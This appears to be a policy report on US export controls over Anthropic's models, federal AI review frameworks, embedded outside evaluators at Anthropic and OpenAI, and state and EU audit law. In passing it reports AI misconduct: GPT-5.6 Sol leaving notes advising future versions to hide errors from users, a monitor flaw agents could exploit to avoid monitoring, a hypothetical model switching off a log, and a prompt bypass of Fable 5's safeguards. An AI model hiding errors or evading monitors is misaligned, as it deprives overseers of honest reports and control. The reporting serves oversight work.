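Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports a more specific concern, that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. Anthropic traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. These explanations are compatible, because a way around the safeguards is more dangerous if hostile users are looking for one. But Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence of the bypass.

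Anthropic's description of its models supports the government's general worry. The company says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same underlying model, so it relies on safeguards to keep those abilities from the public.

The evidence about this particular bypass is much weaker. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If so, the bypass gave attackers no new capability, and a worldwide recall was disproportionate. But Anthropic ran these tests itself. The government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also examined the safeguards, but De Mooy writes that the administration had reportedly told CAISI in June to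 stop publishing its assessments.

### How an export control reaches a hosted model

A customer who uses Fable 5 never receives the model. The customer sends a prompt to a data centre and gets text back. Commerce had to take several legal steps to treat this as an export, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

1. It classed the model as something that export law covers, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations that go with it.
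2. It treated remote use of the model as a "release" to the user.
3. It applied an established rule under which a release to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it is how the order reached Anthropic's own staff.
4. It imposed the licence requirement through an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence, without a published rule.

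According to the law and policy journal Just Security, Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. The first two steps are new. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce took the view that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think Commerce lacks that power. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, yet it applied to every foreign person worldwide. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented, though it accepts that the diversion risk had a factual basis.

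Within a week, members of Congress asked for the legal basis. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires for controls on emerging technologies. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

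Legion LegalTech, a customer, also sued over the order in Washington on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, and no court is known to have ruled on their legality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the underlying legal question unsettled, so the next developer to receive such a letter will not know whether it is lawful.

### The approved-user list

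Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex and for their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the terms. Lutnick wrote that he had found appropriate safeguards in place, and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", a phrase he did not explain. He reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

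A list of approved users restricts who can use a model but does not change the model. This is a sensible response to the fear of foreign diversion, because a hospital or power company can still use Mythos 5 to find its own weaknesses before an attacker does. It is less useful if the model misbehaves, since that can harm an approved user as easily as anyone else. The government has not published its criteria for inclusion, so a company left off the list could not know whether officials thought it unsafe or had never considered it.

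The second letter also allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, but Mayer Brown notes that it did not address exemptions for Fable 5. If any of the people repairing Fable 5's safeguards were foreign nationals, the order barred them from using the model until the government withdrew the controls on 30 June. An access rule meant to protect security can therefore weaken a developer's safety function.

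OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed a less formal route. Mayer Brown quotes a notice of 26 June from a developer it does not name, evidently OpenAI. The company had shown officials what the models could do and, at their request, first gave access to a few "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". The restricted stage lasted two weeks, according to De Mooy, who describes the organisations with access as approved. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, calls them vetted. The notice establishes only that OpenAI gave officials the customers' names, although these descriptions suggest that officials approved each customer individually. It is not public whether officials could reject a customer, or ever did.

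### What the government asked for in return

The known terms for Fable 5's return concerned its safeguards. Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls, so the department had its own technical staff to advise on lifting them.

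Anthropic also announced four commitments to the government:

- early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- quick notice of serious bypasses and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint security research;
- work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

None of these specifies who appoints Anthropic's head of safety, who can overrule that person or who controls the safety budget. The closest is a promise to assign technical staff to work with government evaluators, which would give officials people to question but no authority over how the company makes decisions. Anthropic also disclosed that, in the month before launch, it had doubled the number of staff working on Fable 5's safeguards by moving people from other teams. There is no public sign that anyone asked which managers set those people's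 pay during the transfer, or whether the same managers wanted the model released on 9 June, as an official interested in independence would have done.

Every publicly known criterion concerned what the models could do, how well the safeguards worked or who the users were. However, Lutnick's phrase about protocols and releases could cover private terms on governance, and officials may have discussed such terms in meetings.

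There is a good argument for not examining a developer's organisation during an emergency. Government testers can check in days whether a classifier blocks a given prompt, whereas a study of reporting lines takes longer and would not have shown whether the fix worked. But the test covered a known flaw at one moment. Anthropic has promised to report "significant" bypasses, and someone inside the company must decide which ones are significant, perhaps a week before a launch. Whether that person can report a bypass without the launch team's consent will affect which future bypasses the government learns about.

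### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review for models with advanced hacking abilities. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the text of the order, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of those abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The order also told agencies to design a framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select.

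According to another analysis in Just Security, the order's 30-day period comes before release to the trusted partners, and the order sets no date by which the public must get the model. A developer and the government could therefore keep a model among the trusted partners indefinitely. Many summaries imprecisely describe the period as 30 days before public release.

An earlier draft reportedly included a request for up to 90 days. Trump pulled it on 21 May over concerns that it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The final version states that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is hard to reconcile with what Lutnick wrote when the controls ended. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic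 Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes him as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

The two statements are legally compatible, because the disclaimer limits only what that section of the order authorises, and Lutnick relied on export law. But the distinction gives developers little reassurance, since a company that declines the voluntary review knows that Commerce can still impose a licence requirement by letter at short notice. Even after Commerce withdrew the licence requirement, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to widen access to Mythos 5.

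The order comes closest to addressing how a developer is organised when it mentions "insider-risk" requirements. In context, these are among the protections that apply when a developer gives the government a model, along with confidentiality and intellectual property. They do not require a developer to separate its safety staff from its product teams.

### The unpublished framework

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised the framework in August but did not release it. By early September, when a coalition of left and right called for its publication, large developers had read it but open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many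 Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

No published text of the framework had surfaced by early December, so it is unknown whether it sets any condition on a developer's internal organisation. The federal initiative that does address this is a separate voluntary accord. Its signatories aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

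The framework may also be broader than the order behind it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes a description of the framework as covering "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. The order bases coverage on hacking ability. If the description is accurate, a developer could face review for a model that isn't especially capable of cyberattacks.

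The think tank describes the result as licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same view by 26 June, citing the recall of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6. De Mooy accepts that governments may review dangerous technology before release and that some test details must remain secret, but she objects to unlimited discretion. She asks for public thresholds, a maximum period after which release is the default, written reasons, published criteria for choosing users and a right of appeal.

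Her best evidence is that export control has long worked this way. For decades the government published thresholds, such as the bit length of encryption, so a company could tell in advance whether it needed a licence, but kept its methods of assessment classified. Officials could similarly publish how long each review took and how it ended without revealing how to attack a power grid. AI hacking ability is harder to reduce to a single public number than encryption strength, and developers might train models to score just under that number. That is a reason to keep the test secret, but it does not justify secrecy about deadlines, appeals or the reasons for decisions.

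Anthropic's position is close to De Mooy's. In its statement on the day of the order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set by statute. It objected to how the government used its power in this case, and later asked for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

### The government as customer

The government that reviews these models also buys them, and its biggest dispute with Anthropic was over how it could use them. During the winter, the Defense Department sought to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that after talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had the company designated a supply chain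 risk. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move, according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

No public evidence shows that this quarrel caused the June order, and the limits on GPT-5.6 count somewhat against it, since OpenAI was on good terms with the Pentagon. But Anthropic received a legal order with penalties, while OpenAI received a request. That may be because Anthropic's models were already on sale, but outsiders cannot rule out the quarrel as the reason while the criteria are secret. Executive Order 14409 also builds in the conflict, because the NSA, whose director decides which models the framework covers, is part of the Defense Department. Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation in the 1970s but has made no such division for AI.

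The Pentagon argues that a supplier's restrictions are themselves a danger. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, even though the department's suppliers are largely weapons developers (reposted in Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). A commander who relies on a model has reason to worry that it will refuse a task during an operation. Anthropic's defenders reply that the department could have bought another product without labelling the company a risk. In a court filing, 17 former national security officials argued that Hegseth announced his decision four days before he made the formal determination and supplied the reasons afterwards. They also warned that no company can promise safety "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

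The courts have split because the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on the first. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record "slim". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found the designation invalid under that statute and unconstitutional because it retaliated against the company for its public statements. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) attributes the difference mainly to intent. The first statute requires a bad motive, and the appeals court held that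 the second does not, so it was enough that the department reasonably saw a risk. The dissenting judge would have required malice under both.

The appeals court's reasoning creates a problem for anyone who wants independent safeguards. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court still thought it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The court also cited tasks the model had refused, although Anthropic later resolved those problems. On this reasoning, a military buyer may exclude a developer for being able to keep a filter in place against the buyer's wishes. One agency could then require a developer to protect its safeguards from customers while another punished it for doing so.

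Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision had emerged by early December, so the second designation remained in force.

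## Outside assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to invite in independent observers, on terms the companies negotiated themselves. Neither California's agreement with OpenAI nor the federal orders had put such observers inside a developer. At Anthropic, an outside team could probably find out that a manager had overruled a safety reviewer, and could publish it. At OpenAI, outsiders would struggle to learn of the same event, and would need either the company's confirmation or separate proof before publishing it.

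### The September pledges and the White House Accord

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The first step of his plan was to embed outside evaluators in the companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Sam Altman pledged that day that OpenAI would do the same. He promised the evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. That is a broad promise, because an employee can usually read internal messages, look up who approved a change and ask a colleague why.

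On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The companies describe the audit commitment differently. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls it a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". OpenAI says it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls", in a post quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An assessment of safety controls could examine who may override them. A company could satisfy Anthropic's wording without that examination, by hiring evaluators to test its models for dangerous abilities.

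The board committee comes closer to institutional separation, but outsiders could find it as hard to tell whether it uses its powers as they do with OpenAI's committee.

### METR's access at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR, a nonprofit evaluator, employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues.

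METR can publish findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction if it does not reveal the redacted content. Including practices is important for a separation condition because it lets METR report on how the company makes decisions as well as how its models behave.

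Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic worries that details of its architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic reports that Anthropic will still generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

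- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
- The third adds employee-like access, and only METR has it.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic can therefore veto what SecureBio publishes on one of the most serious risks, but says it will consider wider rights after the review.

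METR's new rights are much stronger than those evaluators had a few months earlier. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) disclosed. In September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's (2026) summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5.

On 5 November, METR published two reports on Anthropic from a project that began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. Over 11 weeks, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its evidence included staff interviews and informal Slack polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether the findings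 depended on it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The other report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is more relevant to a developer's judgement of itself. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An outsider had examined confidential evidence and publicly questioned a developer's reading of its own rules. None of the state's rights under the California memorandum had led to such a public challenge.

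Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reprinted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. This is a good reason to withhold a training method, but it would be a poor one for withholding the name of the committee that approved a launch, because a competitor could do very little with the name.

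### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI tried a smaller arrangement from 21 July to 11 August, when one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tested the system that monitors its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers worked under escort on company devices that never left the premises. They found flaws, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The public received a broad summary rather than the 61-page report given to OpenAI, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

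On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research and Transluce evaluate AI models for safety risks, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The table draws on OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by thezvi, and on reports of the assessors' terms by thezvi and Boise State Public Radio.

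| Assessor | Question | Duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | Four months | Selected models, training data, test results, flagged behaviour and approved staff | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR | How did models misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | None reported | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring records, all from that run | Findings, after redactions |
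| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests, and what do they miss? | Six weeks | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and approved staff | Findings, but nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What can a model's internal workings reveal about faults in training? | None reported | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons and findings as work proceeds, with OpenAI's researchers as the main readers |

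METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. It had proposed a broader survey of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what developers intend), and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two agreeing on its scope.

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to auditing, because its findings are meant mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. Transluce may eventually come closest to examining who approves a model. OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-on assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform release decisions.

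### Apollo's claims and publication rules

Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI. They will assess four claims about "subversion", which here means a model covertly working against its developers' intentions:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
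4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claims cover stages from a model's training to its use, and each needs different evidence. For the first, Apollo can examine training runs together with the model's written reasoning and the rewards it received. The third requires records of what models did while employees used them. OpenAI has already found one worrying case in training, in which GPT-5.6 Sol began to leave notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

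OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest others. If an employee OpenAI has not selected approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because it might be unfavourable.

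OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but again not simply because it dislikes the finding. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to judge them.

Apollo also cannot publish information it learned from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

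The rule has a sensible purpose. An engineer may misremember an event or repeat a rumour, and a careful assessor would want a second source anyway. But even when an employee has told the assessors the truth, they still need the company to confirm it, and the company can confirm some staff statements and decline to confirm others.

### An overruled reviewer

Suppose a monitor at OpenAI flags a model for switching off a log. Employees are already using the model, and a safety reviewer asks to suspend it until someone finds the cause. The manager in charge of the rollout refuses, and the model stays in use.

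Apollo has the best chance of noticing, since its third claim concerns internal use and it can see flagged behaviour. It would learn from the flag what the model did, but probably not that the reviewer had objected. She could tell Apollo herself if OpenAI had put her on the list. Otherwise, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before discussing the matter, and OpenAI would probably learn that she had gone to the assessors.

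If Apollo did hear her account, it would look for corroboration. A written record of her objection and the manager's reply would be enough, but the records OpenAI has promised mostly cover models and training. The argument probably took place in internal messages, and Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says no assessor at OpenAI can read those.

Without such a record, Apollo would need OpenAI to attest that the manager had overruled the reviewer. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could publish the refusal. If Apollo could give little detail, the public might learn only that OpenAI had not confirmed an employee's statement about internal use. That would still be useful, because a lawmaker or journalist could ask what the statement was.

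The other three assessors would be unlikely to help. METR is looking at a training run, but this dispute arose during internal use. Transluce is examining tests, and Goodfire is studying the inside of models.

At Anthropic, the reviewer could speak to METR as she would to a colleague. METR could search the internal systems for a record of the dispute and publish the result as a finding about the company's practices. Legal privilege would be a serious obstacle. If the manager had asked a company lawyer whether he could refuse, METR probably couldn't see their exchange. Publication could also expose the reviewer, because her manager would recognise the episode even if METR left out her name.

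Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review its risk assessment and published the criticisms, which made an internal disagreement public. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the review as saying that a decision to raise the risk level "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. An assessor with METR's access could ask who made the final decision and whether that person was also responsible for launches.

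### The dispute over OpenAI's access

Von Arx objects that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. She says interviews help outsiders find their blind spots. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves each member of the assessment teams and that each assessor gets different terms.

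The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed see the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Another, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the September promise "an awkward overpromise". Both men are in a dispute with their former employer, but the published terms support them on the main point. An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and could not read internal messages would find it hard to do the job.

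OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list and have a process for getting company statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's assurance work, said that assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

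Part of this reply has independent support. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that the science of AI loss of control is immature. Cotra writes that companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. If Cotra is right, OpenAI and its assessors have good reason to start with a few defined claims and learn from them.

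But the reply is much less persuasive on access to people and messages. Anthropic had announced employee-like access a month earlier, so OpenAI had at least one example to copy. Finding out whether a manager overruled a reviewer also requires no new science, since ordinary auditors do it by reading correspondence and interviewing both people separately.

### Testing a model and examining its approvers

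thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments addresses whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. All four could go well while the head of safety had no power to stop the launch of the next model, which nobody has tested yet.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, could not properly run tests to verify the final version of the safeguards on GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI relied on its own testing campaigns, which it said had confirmed that the safeguards blocked all verified serious attacks. More testing could have settled whether the safeguards worked, but someone would have had to examine the company to find out who decided to launch without the institute's confirmation and whether any safety staff objected.

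METR similarly limited the scope of its September study of Claude Opus 5.5, which collected evidence about the model's abilities and was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The embedded team has broader rights, which could extend to examining how Anthropic applies its policies. The team will have to show in its report whether it used those rights to examine reporting lines and disputed decisions.

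Even with full access, a small team would have more material than it could read. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total and, according to Mother Jones, had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned in their report that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Assessing institutional separation is easier because there are far fewer launch decisions to review than model actions, and six people could read the full file on every launch in a year.

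### The security risk of letting outsiders in

AI companies fear that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. Outside organisations can also be easier targets than the companies. METR (2026) disclosed two of its own security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident, but it called both near misses and increased its spending on security.

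METR protects confidential information mainly by limiting who can see it. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and most of METR's own staff cannot see information at the strictest level. At Anthropic, the embedded team works separately even from METR researchers who collaborate with the company on other projects. This reduces the damage one leak could do, but it also means that fewer colleagues can check the team's reasoning.

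Besides leaks, outside testing carries the risk that a model will go beyond the intended limits of a test. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had identified such incidents, which happened partly because of how the tests had been set up. An assessor who runs a model with its safeguards lowered needs containment as strong as the developer's.

Company laptops and offices help with both problems, because the data and the models stay where the developer can protect them. The developer may also be able to see which files an assessor opens and whom she meets. This matters little for a study of model behaviour, but in an inquiry into whether managers overrule safety staff, it could warn those managers in advance. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would remove part of the problem with little loss of security.

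### Who pays, and who can end the access

METR is funded by donations. It says it has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use significant free access to the companies' models. In August, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could probably keep operating if it lost any one company's goodwill.

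Others have closer commercial ties. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is due to evaluate Anthropic's models, and Accenture and Anthropic have each agreed to commit at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally, and it is hard to see how a partner on that scale meets this standard. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, which suggests that it values its independence, but assessing a possible buyer is still awkward. It is unclear from press accounts of the November agreements whether OpenAI pays its assessors.

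Access is probably a bigger problem for METR than money, because its work depends on access that only the developers can give. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose who reviews them. Apollo's pilot with OpenAI ends after four months and Transluce's first assessment after six weeks, so OpenAI could stop working with a critical assessor by declining another engagement, without having to expel it.

Anthropic compares its programme with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is that bank examiners have a legal right to be there, so the bank cannot remove them. METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, and no law requires the company to replace METR if the arrangement ends.

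## Audit and governance duties in state, EU and proposed federal law

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, so a company that loses its auditor over a disagreement will have to find another. The auditor will mostly check whether the company follows rules it wrote itself. None of the state laws below requires a developer to separate its safety staff from its product teams or to get an official's approval before a release. The European Union goes further on both points. Its voluntary code describes a risk executive who is separate from research and product development, and the European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market after release.

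| Law | Who is covered | Governance duty | Auditor independence | Start | Penalty | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework that describes internal governance | No audit required | 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation | None |
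| California SB 813 | Auditors who seek state designation | None for developers | No operational dependence on the client; fee cannot depend on the result | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Loss of designation | None |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells or conducts certain AI audits | None for developers | No conflicting interests; no job talks with the client during the audit | Register due by 1 January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement | None |
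| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers internal governance | No financial interest beyond the fee, which cannot depend on the result | In force 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No approval needed before release |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a framework | No audit required | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No approval needed before release |
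| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to include those above 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce serious risks; signatories of the Code also divide up responsibility for them | Internal assurance, with outside help as appropriate | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

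### Disclosing an arrangement and having one

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that "describes how" it approaches ten subjects. These include its internal governance and how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law leaves the content of both to the developer.

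A company could comply with SB 53 while publishing a framework in which its head of product approves every launch after reading a memo from the safety team. A company that instead promised its safety chief a veto would take on more legal risk, because launching over the veto would breach its framework and could bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less. The penalty is also small, at most 0.2 percent of revenue for any company that the main duties cover.

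A developer can also change its framework, and SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the justification for it. On a literal reading, a company could remove the safety chief's veto, launch a model three days later and explain the change three weeks after that. The law forbids materially false statements about whether a company follows its framework, but it exempts those made reasonably and in good faith.

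Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill would have required annual outside audits and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls its successor a "foundational but limited" regime and questions whether disclosure is an adequate answer to catastrophic risk.

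The main defence of SB 53 is that legislators did not know enough to prescribe more. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the dilemma that regulating early may entrench bad policy and regulating late may leave the public exposed. On this view, SB 53 lets companies design their own practices and produces evidence for better laws later. This defence is persuasive for technical matters, such as how to test a model for dangerous biological capabilities, but weaker for reporting lines, because banks and auditors have decades of experience with them.

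The state also receives little evidence. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test, so OpenAI could argue that SB 53 did not require a report.

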